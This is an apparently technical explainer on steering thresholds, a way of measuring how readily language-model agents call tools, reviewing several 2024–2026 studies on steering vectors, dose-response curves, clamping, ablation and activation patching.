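# Steering thresholds as a measure of how readily AI agents act

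## What a steering threshold is and what it depends on

A steering threshold measures how close a language model is to taking an action. To find it, a researcher takes a vector that pushes the model towards acting and adds it to the numbers passed between the model's layers. The researcher then increases the strength of the push in steps, running the model many times at each step. The threshold is the strength at which the model acts in half the runs. A lower threshold suggests that the model was closer to acting without any push.

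### Agents, tool calls and propensity

A language model on its own only continues text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) describes this loop. The model receives a prompt with the task and produces a completion. The program parses an action from the completion, carries it out, and appends the result to the prompt for the next round. Many agents act through tool calls. A tool call is structured output, typically a tool's name and arguments, that makes outside software do something, such as run a search, execute code or send an e-mail. In several model families a special marker opens every tool call, so the first token of the output (a token is a word or a piece of one) shows whether the model is calling a tool or replying in text.

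The scaffold is the fixed text and code around the model. It includes the loop and the fixed parts of the prompt, which *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists as role instructions, tool descriptions and format templates. The scaffold has a large effect on whether the model acts. When Gong and colleagues removed the format template from the prompts of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tool calls nearly disappeared. With the template alone, the probability of a call was close to one, even for requests that only asked the model to discuss some code. Any measurement of readiness to act therefore applies to the model and its scaffold together.

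How readily an agent acts is a propensity rather than a capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensities" to mean systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours. According to the paper, more capability always helps with a task, but too much or too little of a propensity can spoil the result. An agent's action propensity is how likely it is to act in a given kind of situation without steering. Two agents may be equally able to send an e-mail but differ widely in how often they send one that nobody asked for.

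Propensity could be measured as the share of situations in which an agent acts, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that this rate depends on the mix of situations and confuses propensity with capability when some situations are harder than others. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark on when a model should call a tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, reached almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, yet gemma rarely called the tool even where it should have, and Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not. In a test of their own, Dong and colleagues scored each question by how strongly the facts favour acting, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the rate at which a model answers yes. The slope of the curve shows how well the model tells good occasions for acting from bad ones.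 The point where the curve crosses one half, which they call the criterion, shows how much evidence the model needs before it favours acting. They also found that steering moves the criterion, which is some reason to hope that a steering sweep measures readiness rather than understanding.

A steering curve has the same shape, but its horizontal axis shows the strength of an internal push instead of the evidence in the question. A push can also come from outside the model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a procedure in which system prompts shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 before the researcher scores its answers.

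Rates are also hard to measure for rare actions. If an agent acts in 0 of 200 runs, the result shows only that its true rate is probably below about 1.5%, because at a rate of p the chance of seeing no action is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. An agent that acts once in 100 runs would still get through 200 runs without acting about 13% of the time, and one that acts once in 100,000 runs would almost always do so. If neither acts, the researcher cannot tell which is more likely to act, although the first is a thousand times as likely. The researcher would need about 100,000 runs to expect a single action from the second agent. Steering could be a quicker way to compare them, because if the researcher pushes both with the same force, the one that was closer to acting should start sooner.

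In the simplest cases, researchers can use a graded measure that takes less compute. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, passed each question through the model once and recorded the log-probability of the marker that opens a tool call. This requires no steering or generated text, and it can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand call from a one-in-a-million call. But it covers only calls at the very start of the output. Some calls come in the middle of an answer, so Chen and colleagues generated full responses whenever they needed absolute rates. When an action takes shape over several turns, such as deleting a file after a long search, no single token's probability can measure how likely it is. Researchers who study such actions can only count how often they occur, and steering is a way to raise those counts above zero.

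### Making the vector and adding it

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through all of the model's layers. Each layer computes something from the current values and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting values and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) starts from the common hypothesis that models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of possible stream values. If that is right, moving the stream along a concept's direction should strengthen that concept in the output.

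To find a direction, researchers usually subtract one average from another. They collect prompts on which the model acts, or leans towards acting, and prompts on which it does not, and record the residual stream at one layer for each. Then

vector = mean stream where the model acts − mean stream where it refrains

Anything the two groups share, such as the chat format or the list of tools, cancels out. Chen and colleagues ranked a few thousand questions by the log-probability of the tool-call marker and used the highest- and lowest-ranked as their two groups. Gong and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a single verb, such as *write* against *discuss*, and averaged the difference over 300 pairs. Both methods produce an act-versus-refrain vector, but the two vectors may point in different directions. If the groups also differ in topic, the vector will partly reflect that difference.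 Chen and colleagues limited this risk by giving the model several tools at once, so that the questions most likely to prompt a call were a near-even mix of trivia, arithmetic and text puzzles.

During a run the researcher adds a multiple of the vector at the chosen layer:

steered stream = stream + coefficient × vector

The coefficient sets how strongly the vector is applied. Zero leaves the model unchanged, positive values push it towards acting, and negative values push it towards refraining. Chen and colleagues add the vector at every position in the text, while Gong and colleagues add it only at the last position of the prompt. The effect also depends on the layer. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, even a strong push below layer 7 hardly changed the probability of a call, whereas pushes in layers 21 to 24 had a large and orderly effect. A threshold therefore applies to one vector,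 added in one way at one layer, and the same agent will have other thresholds if any of these change.

The method is a few years old. LessWrong's index page *Activation Engineering* lists a May 2023 post on adding a vector to GPT-2-XL and a January 2024 post on contrastive vectors in Llama-2. Rahn and colleagues were early to use the method on agents, in 2024. They weighted a vector by the agent's uncertainty over its next action, which led the agent to explore more in a game of choosing between two buttons.

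### Drawing and reading the curve

A dose-response curve for steering plots the rate of action against the coefficient, as pharmacologists plot the response to a drug against its dose. The researcher fixes a grid of coefficients, runs the agent on the same tasks at each one, and records whether the action occurred in each run. Chen and colleagues used seven coefficients from −2 to +3 for their main curves, with 200 questions from each of three datasets. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared curves for the same models in chat and in an agent scaffold. Pinto fitted curves only where the grid had at least five doses, spanned at least a fourfold range and contained the curve's midpoint. Only one of 25 paired grids in Pinto's earlier data met that standard.

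The baseline is the agent's ordinary rate of action, measured at coefficient zero. It ranged from 7% to 83% across the five models in Chen and colleagues' study. The onset is the lowest coefficient above zero at which the rate differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain. It depends on the number of runs as well as on the agent, because more runs reveal smaller differences. The threshold is the coefficient, higher than the onset, at which the curve crosses 50%. If the researcher fits an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, the threshold is the same as the curve's midpoint, which pharmacologists call the EC50. But the curve may level off at a lower ceiling. If it starts near zero and levels off at 80%, its midpoint is at a rate of 40%, and the threshold is at a higher coefficient than the midpoint. If it levels off below 50%, it still has a midpoint but no threshold, because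 the rate never reaches 50%.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a different definition. Its "threshold boost" is the strength at which a judge scores the model's first attempt at 30 out of 100 on average, found by a bisection search instead of a grid. This strength was hard to calibrate exactly because responses were either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so the scores fell into two clumps. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar jump in tool choice. As the researchers scaled up the vector, the similarities they measured inside the model changed smoothly, but the tool call in the output switched at one point.

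A smooth curve can therefore consist of many sharp flips. If the model always outputs its most probable token, and each prompt flips once and stays flipped, then every prompt has its own flipping point. The curve over 200 prompts counts how many have flipped at each steering strength, and the threshold is the median flipping point. A gentle slope may then mean only that the prompts differ widely in where they flip.

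The operating window is the range of coefficients low enough that the text stays coherent and the tool calls stay well formed. Chen and colleagues reached the upper end of this window at +3, where their primary model began to produce malformed calls in the setting with the highest baseline. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers personality traits and similar behaviours, reports that the trait grew stronger at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then faded, while coherence fell sharply as the coefficient rose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that with an extremely large vector the output no longer depends on the prompt, because the model rescales its residual stream to a standard size before it computes the output, and the vector outweighs everything else in the stream. A rate of action measured in that region reflects the vector and doesn't measure the agent's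 readiness to act in the situation at hand.

Pinto excluded one sweep of the open model OLMo-2-7B as an agent, in which damaged output had corrupted the midpoint. The measured response reached 0.995 at a dose of 30 but had fallen to zero at 43, after the output had lost coherence. The fitting routine still returned a midpoint of 37.1, on the falling side of the curve. By that figure, the agent needed a dose about 20 units higher than the same model in chat. Judged by where the raw data crossed one half, it needed a dose about 3.6 units lower.

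Disturbance alone can also change what an agent does, regardless of the vector's direction, so researchers repeat the sweep with a random vector of equal length. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a vector associated with an action switched the agent to the intended action in 3.6% of cases, and a random vector did so at the same rate. Without the control, this figure could have been mistaken for a weak effect. The random vector also has to be tested at high strengths, where it can have a considerable effect. When Gong and colleagues subtracted 1.5 times their vector on requests that normally led to a tool call, every call disappeared, but a random vector of the same length also removed 16.2% of them. Random vectors differ in how much they disturb a model, and Pinto used at least five for each sweep.

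### A straight line in log-odds

The simplest model of the curve uses log-odds. The odds of acting are the probability of acting divided by the probability of not acting, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, about 12% to −2, and about 1.8% to −4. Suppose that every unit of the coefficient adds the same amount:

log-odds of acting = b + s × coefficient

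Here b is the baseline and s is the sensitivity, the change in log-odds per unit of coefficient. (Dong and colleagues use "sensitivity" for something else, the slope of a model's answers against the evidence.) A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in probability. The agent acts in half the runs when the log-odds are zero, so

threshold = −b / s

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives the straight line from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. The researchers tested it by steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and asking whether it would say various statements. The share of answers that matched the persona followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength changed. They fitted a model that also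 accounted for the number of examples in the prompt, and its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the results. The line held only for steering coefficients from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for two others. Some models, including Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. The results are averages over many single yes-or-no questions, and the behaviour of an agent that works through twenty turns is harder to predict.

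Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derive an S-shaped curve, but from a simplified model of next-token prediction. In their formula, the prompt stretches or shifts the curve horizontally, so the same vector can have a different threshold in every context. Their experiments on real models mostly matched the predicted shape. In some of the exceptions, punctuation marks had become the most probable tokens and the text had degenerated.

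In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, each example of the persona's behaviour in the prompt raised the log-odds further, so the model needed less steering to reach a probability of one half. An agent's prompt grows with every turn, and its own earlier tool calls may work as examples of calling tools. If they do, the threshold will be lower on the tenth turn than on the first.

When two agents have the same sensitivity, their thresholds rank them correctly, even if both act too rarely for counting to distinguish them. Suppose s is 2 for both, and b is −6 for one and −12 for the other. The first acts in about 1 run in 400 and the second in about 1 in 160,000, so probably neither would act in 200 runs. Their thresholds are 3 and 6, which are easy to tell apart in a sweep.

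Nothing guarantees equal sensitivity, however. Let Model A have b = −4 and s = 2, and let Model B have b = −2 and s = 0.5. Their rates of action are then:

| Coefficient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 1 | 12% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 38% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

Without steering, Model B acts more than six times as often as Model A. Yet B's threshold is 4 and A's is 2, so a ranking by threshold would list A as readier to act. The curves cross at a coefficient of about 1.3, where both models act in 21% of runs. B's threshold is high because its sensitivity is low, and low sensitivity can have causes unrelated to propensity. The researcher's vector may capture the relevant direction poorly in B, the layer may have been a bad choice, or one unit of coefficient may be a smaller push in that model.

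Low sensitivity also makes the threshold less certain. With 200 runs at the half-way point, the measured rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. This corresponds to an error in the coefficient of 0.07 on A's steep curve and 0.28 on B's flatter one.

One could report b instead of the threshold. For A and B this would need no steering, since both act often enough for a plain count to show the difference. But for the agent that acts in 0 of 200 runs, a researcher can estimate b only by fitting a line at doses where the agent does act and extending it back to a dose of zero. The estimate then depends on the assumption that the line stays straight at doses where nobody can observe the rate.

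Using the threshold as a score raises two questions. The first is whether it measures propensity, that is, whether agents with lower thresholds act more often without steering. The second is whether researchers can compare thresholds across models, since each model has its own vector, sensitivity and unit of dose.

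## Tool-call rates of five models under increasing steering strength

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues published the most direct sweep of this kind. They gave five open models the same tools and questions, and recorded how often each model called a tool as they changed the steering coefficient. They wanted operators to be able to adjust how often a model calls tools without retraining it, because needless calls waste time and money, and a model that fails to look something up may answer confidently and wrongly. Testing several coefficients also gave them a dose-response curve for each model.

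### Scoring the questions and building the vector

The models could use a web search, a calculator and a Python interpreter. The neutral system prompt allowed the model to use these tools where they would help and added that the model was "not required to use them". The questions came from PopQA, a trivia dataset whose subjects range from famous to almost unknown, and from two other datasets of arithmetic problems and text puzzles.

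To build the vector, Chen and colleagues scored each question by the log-probability of the token that opens a tool call. They took the top 10% and the bottom 10% within each question type, so both groups contain the same mix of trivia, arithmetic and puzzles. They didn't have to label which questions needed a tool, because they used the model's own probabilities to sort them.

Some models have no single token that opens a tool call. OpenAI's gpt-oss models call a tool by choosing a different output channel, so for the one gpt-oss model tested, the researchers compared the probability of a tool call with that of a direct answer. For models that reason before they answer, the researchers had to bypass the reasoning to get a score.

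To measure call rates, the researchers added the vector at one layer (layer 22 in Qwen3-4B, layer 35 in Google's Gemma-4-E4B) and let the model write up to 384 tokens. They then parsed the tool's name from each call. A call that named no tool on the list counted as malformed. A response counted as degenerate if it was empty or repeated a short stretch of text at least five times near its start.

### The five curves and their thresholds

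Baseline call rates ranged from 7% for Qwen3-4B to 83% for the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters. Steering at a coefficient of −2 lowered all five rates to 0%, while +2 raised four of them to 100% and Qwen3-4B's to 82%. The same method therefore worked on models that use tools too little and on models that use them too much. At high steering strengths, some calls were malformed or named tools that did not exist. These calls are still attempts to act, so the measured rate at those strengths depends on whether researchers count them.

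The rates at steering strengths −2, 0 and +2 locate each threshold only roughly. Qwen3-4B crosses 50% somewhere between 0 and +2, and the 30-billion-parameter model somewhere between −2 and 0. The larger model's threshold is negative because it calls tools on more than half the questions without steering, so bringing its rate down to 50% takes steering towards refraining. If a model's rate rises with steering strength, the sign of its threshold shows only whether its unsteered rate is above or below 50%.

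Narrowing these ranges requires assuming a shape for the curve. Suppose the log-odds rise linearly with the steering coefficient. For Qwen3-4B, they rise from −2.6 at a coefficient of 0 to +1.5 at +2, which gives a sensitivity of about 2 per unit and a threshold of about 1.26. If the rate itself rose linearly instead, the threshold would be 1.15. If most of the rise came early, the threshold would be lower than both estimates. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the log-odds are 1.6 without steering. At −2 the rate rounds to 0.00, so it is below 0.5% and the log-odds are below −5.3. With linear log-odds, this model's sensitivity is therefore at least 3.4 per unit, and its threshold lies between about −0.46 and 0.

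The full grid is finer, with seven coefficients from −2 to +3, but they are still 0.83 apart on average. An interval that wide is enough to separate Qwen3-4B from the 30-billion-parameter model, but their baselines already do that. It would often be too wide to rank two models with similar baselines, which is where a threshold would need to add information. A researcher who wanted thresholds from this set-up would run the coarse sweep first, then use most of the remaining runs to test closely spaced coefficients around the crossing.

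The sampling settings also shaped the curves. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens even more likely, and a "top-p" of 0.8, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 80% and discards the rest. If the only plausible first tokens are the one that opens a call and one ordinary word, and the sampler applies the temperature first, as is usual, then a call with an original probability below about 27% never appears and one above about 73% always does. Each question therefore switches between never and always producing a call over a narrow range of doses, much as it would if the model always picked its most probable token.

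With top-p at 0.8, the sampler discards the least likely tokens, so a model that never calls a tool in 200 runs could still have a 10% or 20% probability of a call at the first token. The log-probability score still reflects that probability because the researchers read it before the sampler discards anything.

### Where the additional calls land

Steering that made the model call tools at random would also produce a smooth curve. To see which questions prompted the additional calls, Chen and colleagues sorted the PopQA questions by the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page and drew 40 questions from each tenth. "What is the capital of India?" is near the top, with about 1.3 million views, and a question about which country contains the Valea Seacă River is near the bottom, with two. When they steered Qwen3-4B towards calling tools, the model called them mostly on the obscure questions,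 which it could not answer from memory.

This supports reading the threshold as a measure of readiness, at least within one model. The steering was the same for every question, so the model started calling tools first on the questions where it was already closest to doing so. If those are also the questions where a call is most useful, the order reflects a sensible pattern in the model's unsteered behaviour rather than an accident of the steering vector.

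The calls were also useful. With a live search engine connected, one sweep of the coefficient raised accuracy on open-domain questions from 0.29 to 0.56. The researchers combined steering with two system prompts, the neutral one and one that encouraged the model to check obscure facts by searching. They plotted the accuracy of each combination against its cost and kept those that no other combination beat on both. The gain in accuracy does not measure propensity, but it rules out the possibility that the extra calls merely had the right format.

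Chen and colleagues also tested the vector on six tools they had not used to build it: translation, weather, unit conversion, e-mail, database queries and stock prices. It steered each of them about as strongly as a vector built for that tool alone. This included e-mail, the most relevant of the six to unwanted actions because the tool's description presented sending as irreversible. Deciding to call a tool therefore seems to have a component shared across tools, and one vector could serve for sweeps over many kinds of action. The thresholds would still differ by tool. A model may need a much stronger push to send an e-mail than to look up the weather, and thresholds could measure that difference.

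### Saturation, reversal and clamping

The straight line in log-odds is only an approximation, and the tests on Qwen3-4B show where it fails. Chen and colleagues swept the coefficient from −4 to +4 at each layer and recorded the change in the log-probability of the opening token. At layer 22, which they used for steering, the log-probability moved by 37 nats (natural-log units) over the whole sweep, a factor of about 10^16 in probability. About 80% of that movement occurred between −2 and +2, so the average slope was about 7.4 nats per unit within that range and about 1.9 outside it.

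This flattening is partly arithmetic. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so it levels off once a call is nearly certain, whereas log-odds could keep rising. The flattening matters most for a model that needs strong steering before it acts. If its threshold lies in the outer part of the range, a line fitted to the inner part will underestimate the threshold. A line fitted to the outer part and extended back to a dose of zero will overestimate the baseline, making the model look readier to act than it is.

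With two plausible first tokens and the sampling settings above, a model goes from never calling a tool on a given question to always calling one over a change of about 1.9 nats. At a slope of 7.4 nats per unit, that takes roughly a quarter of a unit of steering strength. Qwen3-4B's call rate rose from 7% to 82% over a much wider range, which fits with the questions having widely scattered thresholds.

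At layer 27, doubling the coefficient from −2 to −4 weakened the suppression. The log-probability of a call fell by 11.6 nats at −2 but by only 3.9 at −4. When the curve turns back like this, two different coefficients can produce the same call rate. A bisection search relies on a stronger push having a stronger effect, so it may settle on the wrong one. The swings were even larger and less reliable in the last few layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the decision forms in the middle to late layers, and that a vector added after that point increasingly affects the output rather than the decision. They chose the layer where control was strong and orderly. This makes sense for adjusting the model's behavior, but a layer chosen for its strong response also tends to have a low threshold.

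Clamping is a different way to intervene, and it produced the most puzzling result of the study. The projection of the residual stream onto the vector is a single number that shows how far the stream lies along the vector's direction. Steering adds the same amount to this number for every question. Clamping replaces it with a fixed value:

clamped stream = stream + (target − projection) × unit vector

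The researchers expressed the target in standard deviations above or below the model's usual mean projection. They tested two models on 150 mixed questions, with these call rates:

| Projection | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Not clamped | 5% | 37% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 1% | 1% |
| 1 below | 2% | 17% |
| At the mean | 3% | 61% |
| 1 above | 6% | 87% |
| 2 above | 11% | 100% |
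| 3 above | 16% | 100% |

Gemma-4-E4B crosses a 50% tool-call rate at about a quarter of a standard deviation below its mean. Qwen3-4B does not cross 50% in the range tested, although under ordinary steering it crossed 50% below +2 and reached 82%.

Chen and colleagues think that clamping has less effect than steering because it discards information. Steering shifts every question's projection by the same amount, which keeps the differences between questions, while clamping sets every projection to the same value. If the decision depends on the projection together with other features of the question, fixing the projection alone may not be enough.

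The size of the push may also explain part of the gap. One unit of the coefficient adds the full difference between the top and bottom groups. If the projections follow a bell curve, the means of the highest and lowest tenths are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so one unit could be a push of up to 3.5 standard deviations, and two units up to 7. The real figure is lower if the score and the projection are loosely related. On this estimate, the strongest clamp may have moved the average question less than a coefficient of +1 would have. Clamping further out, or reporting steering strength in standard deviations, would show which explanation is right.

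Ablation removes the vector's direction from the stream, which is equivalent to clamping the projection to zero. Ablating the "call a tool" direction raised the tool-call rate to 11% in Qwen3-4B and 90% in Gemma-4-E4B, because the projection is usually negative in both models. Zero is 2.1 standard deviations above the mean in Qwen3-4B and 1.3 above it in Gemma-4-E4B, so removing the direction pushes both models towards calling tools. Both rates match those expected from the clamping results.

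In a further test with search as the only tool, Gemma-4-E4B called it on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of questions about famous ones. After ablation, the rates were 99% and 97%. Chen and colleagues conclude that this direction carries the signal separating known from unknown questions. They may be right, but ablation also raised both rates to nearly 100%, which leaves no room for a large gap whatever the cause. A better test would clamp the projection to a value that gives a moderate call rate and compare the two groups there.

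### What the vector's construction means for a threshold

Chen and colleagues built the vector from the same log-probability that measures propensity without steering. The vector points from questions with a low log-probability to questions with a high one, so if models with higher log-probabilities turned out to have lower thresholds on this vector, some of the agreement would come from how the vector was built. A more demanding test would use a vector made from other material, or an action the log-probability does not cover, such as a tool call in the middle of a long task.

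Because the baseline of every question is known, researchers can check the threshold formula's predictions question by question. Between steering coefficients of −2 and +2, Qwen3-4B's log-odds of a call rose by an average of 7.4 per unit. At that slope, a question with baseline log-odds of −7.4 should flip to a call at a coefficient of about 1, and a question at −3.7 should flip at about 0.5. If these predictions held for tool calls, which are easy to measure, there would be some reason to trust thresholds for actions whose baseline nobody can observe, but little reason if they failed.

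The same coefficient can also steer models by different amounts, because the vector's length depends on how far apart the top and bottom groups lie in each model. If a model's internal state varies little from question to question, its groups lie close together, its vector is short, and a coefficient of +2 changes its state less than it would in a model with more variation. Qwen3-4B's lower rate at +2 could therefore mean that it was further from acting, that it responds less to a change of the same size, or that it received a smaller change.

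The groups of questions also differ between models. Chen and colleagues ranked the questions, so there is always a top tenth, even if the model would not call a tool on any of them. Qwen3-4B calls a tool on about 7% of questions, so its top tenth probably includes some on which it usually does not call one. The 30-billion-parameter model calls a tool on 83% of questions, so its top tenth probably contains only questions on which it almost always does. If so, one unit of coefficient covers the difference between almost never calling a tool and sometimes calling one in the first model, but between not calling one and almost always calling one in the second. Thresholds can't be compared between the five models without a common unit of steering strength.

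### Whether to call and which tool to call

According to Chen and colleagues, their vector changes whether a model calls a tool, not which tool it chooses. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, by Zekun Wu and colleagues, is about which tool a model chooses, a question they contrast with whether it calls one at all. Work on the latter includes the paper by Chen and colleagues, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* by Siu and colleagues (2026), and *ASA* (2026), which uses a probe to determine whether to add or subtract the vector for each request.

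In their main experiments, the researchers removed the decision to act by ending the prompt partway through a tool call, at the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the model only had to write a name. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the residual stream at that position over two example requests. To steer from weather to search, for example, they subtracted the weather average from the search average and added 0.7 times the difference, once, at the same position. They tried all 210 ordered pairs of tools on requests they had not used to compute the averages. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the target tool in 56–78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1%. In three of the models, the researchers also tested a random vector of the same length, which switched at most three of the 210 pairs at any layer tested.

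Steering works less well for switching between similar tools. Among the pairs tested in three models, steering never switched a request for *send_email* to *send_message*. On a list of real software interfaces, the steered call was usually in the right field, such as finance, but went to the right interface only about a third of the time. A model that is easy to steer into acting can therefore still be hard to steer from one action to a similar one.

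The latest version of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* also corrects an earlier one. The first abstract reported switching rates of 77–100% and attributed the effect almost entirely to the direction that raises the score of the first token of the target tool's name. Four of the 15 tools have names that begin with *get*, so when one of them is the target, a rule that checks only the first token counts a call to any of the four as a success. The latest version requires the full name to match and reports rates of 56–78%.

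Chen and colleagues derived a whether-to-call vector from the probability of one token, so it could easily work only by raising that token's score. The threshold would then show how far the token was from being the model's top choice, and little about the decision behind it. Wu and colleagues compared their own vector, which switches the model from one tool to another, with one that only raises the score of the target tool's name and lowers that of the original. At the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the score-raising vector switched 165 of 198 usable pairs and the steering vector switched 150 of 210. At layer 24, the score-raising vector switched 49 pairs and the steering vector switched 125. When they removed the part of the steering vector that acts on the name's score and restored the vector's length, it still switched 113 pairs at layer 24, but only 3 at the last layer. The concern is therefore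 greatest at the last layer, and Chen and colleagues added their vector well before that, at layer 22 of the same model. The same removal test would show how much of their vector's effect depends on the token's score.

Wu and colleagues also tested six steering strengths from 0.3 to 3, with 20 pairs of tools at each. By interpolation, the eight models crossed 50% at strengths between 0.50 and 0.61. The researchers call these estimates from a coarse grid, and Gemma 3 4B, for example, went from 0% at 0.5 to 95% at 0.7. Even so, the eight models, which come from three families, agree far more closely than the five models in the sweep of call rates.

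Much of this agreement probably comes from how steering strength is scaled. A strength of 1 moves the stream by the full distance from one tool's average to the other's, so a request that starts at its own tool's average is exactly half-way at 0.5. A model that simply picked the tool with the nearest average would switch there, however strongly it favored its original choice. The sweep of call rates has no such natural half-way point. Its two groups are the extremes of a ranking, most questions lie between them, and the boundary between calling and answering can fall anywhere between the groups or outside them.

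## A one-word contrast between acting and discussing, tested in seven models

In a study published in October 2026, Gong and colleagues use a sharper contrast than the two ends of a ranking. Their prompts come in pairs that differ in a single verb, which determines whether the model calls a tool. The average difference within these pairs is both the steering vector and a natural unit for the steering coefficient. The researchers also traced how the model produces this difference and found that much of it comes from computation that suppresses tool calls.

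### The paired prompts

In the main experiments, on Qwen3-8B, the system prompt describes one tool, which writes a file, and the required format for calling it. The user then asks the model to save the body of a function in a file called solve.py, and includes the function's name, a description and an example. The paired prompt changes only the word *Save* to *Explore*. The model begins its output with the token that opens a tool call when given *Save*, but begins a text reply when given *Explore*. The other action verbs are *add*, *build*, *complete* and *write*, and the other analysis verbs are *discuss*, *inspect*, *review* and *study*.

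Gong and colleagues collected 500 pairs for each of seven models. They computed the vector from 300 pairs and tested it on the other 200. For Qwen3-8B, the two sets use the same verbs but different mixtures of programming problems. The CodeContests collection supplies 135 of the 200 test tasks but only 63 of the 300 training tasks.

### Finding the decision with activation patching

Activation patching means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that place carries information about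 the landmark. Whatever the two prompts have in common, such as their language, is the same in both runs and doesn't affect the result.

Gong and colleagues copied the residual stream from the action prompt into the analysis prompt, one layer at a time, at either the verb or the last position of the prompt. At layer 24 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, copying the last position made the model respond to every analysis prompt with a tool call. Copying is expected to work at a late layer, because the copied state already contains the results of all earlier layers, and after the last layer it completely determines the next token. The earliest layer at which copying works is therefore more informative.

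To check the choice of layer, the researchers fitted a separate vector at each of four neighbouring layers and tested it on 300 further pairs. The table gives the share of prompts that led to a tool call:

| Request and intervention | Layer 22 | Layer 23 | Layer 24 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis, vector added | 82.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Action, vector subtracted | 45.7% | 12.0% | 0% | 0% |
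| Analysis, random vector added | 0% | 0.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Action, random vector subtracted | 100% | 99.7% | 97.7% | 100% |

Layer 24 is the earliest of the four at which the vector can both start every call and stop every call. It is also the only one at which a random vector of the same length started a substantial share of calls, almost one in five. A sweep at this layer would therefore need several random vectors to show whether that random vector was unusual.

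Starting calls and stopping them are different tests. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, restoring a behaviour shows that the patched state is sufficient for it, while breaking the behaviour shows that the state is necessary, and neither result implies the other. Sufficiency can be easy to achieve. Gong and colleagues recovered all of the normal score for a tool call by copying the outputs of 18 chosen components into the analysis runs, but random sets of 18 recovered 98% of it. Replacing the chosen components in the action runs removed only 60% of the score. Many routes inside the model can lead to a call, so an upward sweep may start calls through a different route from the one the model would use without steering.

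### The natural unit of dose

Because the vector is the difference between the two average states, a coefficient of 1 moves the average analysis state exactly onto the average action state. Measured this way, a threshold is a fraction of the model's own gap between refraining and acting. A threshold of 0.3 would mean that the model needs a push of 30% of the way. (Other units are the subject of "Comparing thresholds across models".)

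At a coefficient of 1, the flip was complete on the held-out pairs. Adding the vector to analysis prompts raised the average logit of the tool-call marker (the model's raw score for that token, before conversion to a probability) from 25.11 to 32.50, and subtracting it from action prompts lowered the average from 32.28 to 24.80. Without steering, the averages for the two kinds of prompt differ by 7.17, so steering covered 103% of the gap in the first case and 104% in the second.

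A complete flip at 1 shows only that the threshold lies between 0 and 1 for analysis prompts, and between −1 and 0 for action prompts. Another experiment narrows these ranges, although Gong and colleagues designed it to test something else. They exchanged the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that transform the stream at a single position, in layers 20 to 23 between the two prompts of each pair. At layer 24 they restored everything except the stream's position along the vector. This moved the analysis prompts an average of 0.75 units towards acting, and 99.5% of them led to a call. It moved the action prompts 0.74 units towards refraining, and 58% of them still led to a call.

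A push of −1 stops every call, so the threshold for action prompts lies between −0.74 and −1, probably close to −0.74. The boundary between calling and replying would then be about a quarter of the way from the average analysis state to the average action state. If analysis prompts have the same boundary, a push of about 0.25 would make half of them lead to a call. This estimate is rough because the size of the shift varied between pairs and the rest of the state differs between the two kinds of prompt. A sweep from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 would give the actual value.

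The unit also shows when a push has left the model's usual range. A push above 1 moves the average analysis state past the average action state in the acting direction. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether an intervention can produce the expected answer through computation that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of this. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task did, but those came from an optimised intervention that they had barred from using the direction that normally carries the answer, which is a much harsher test than adding a difference of means.

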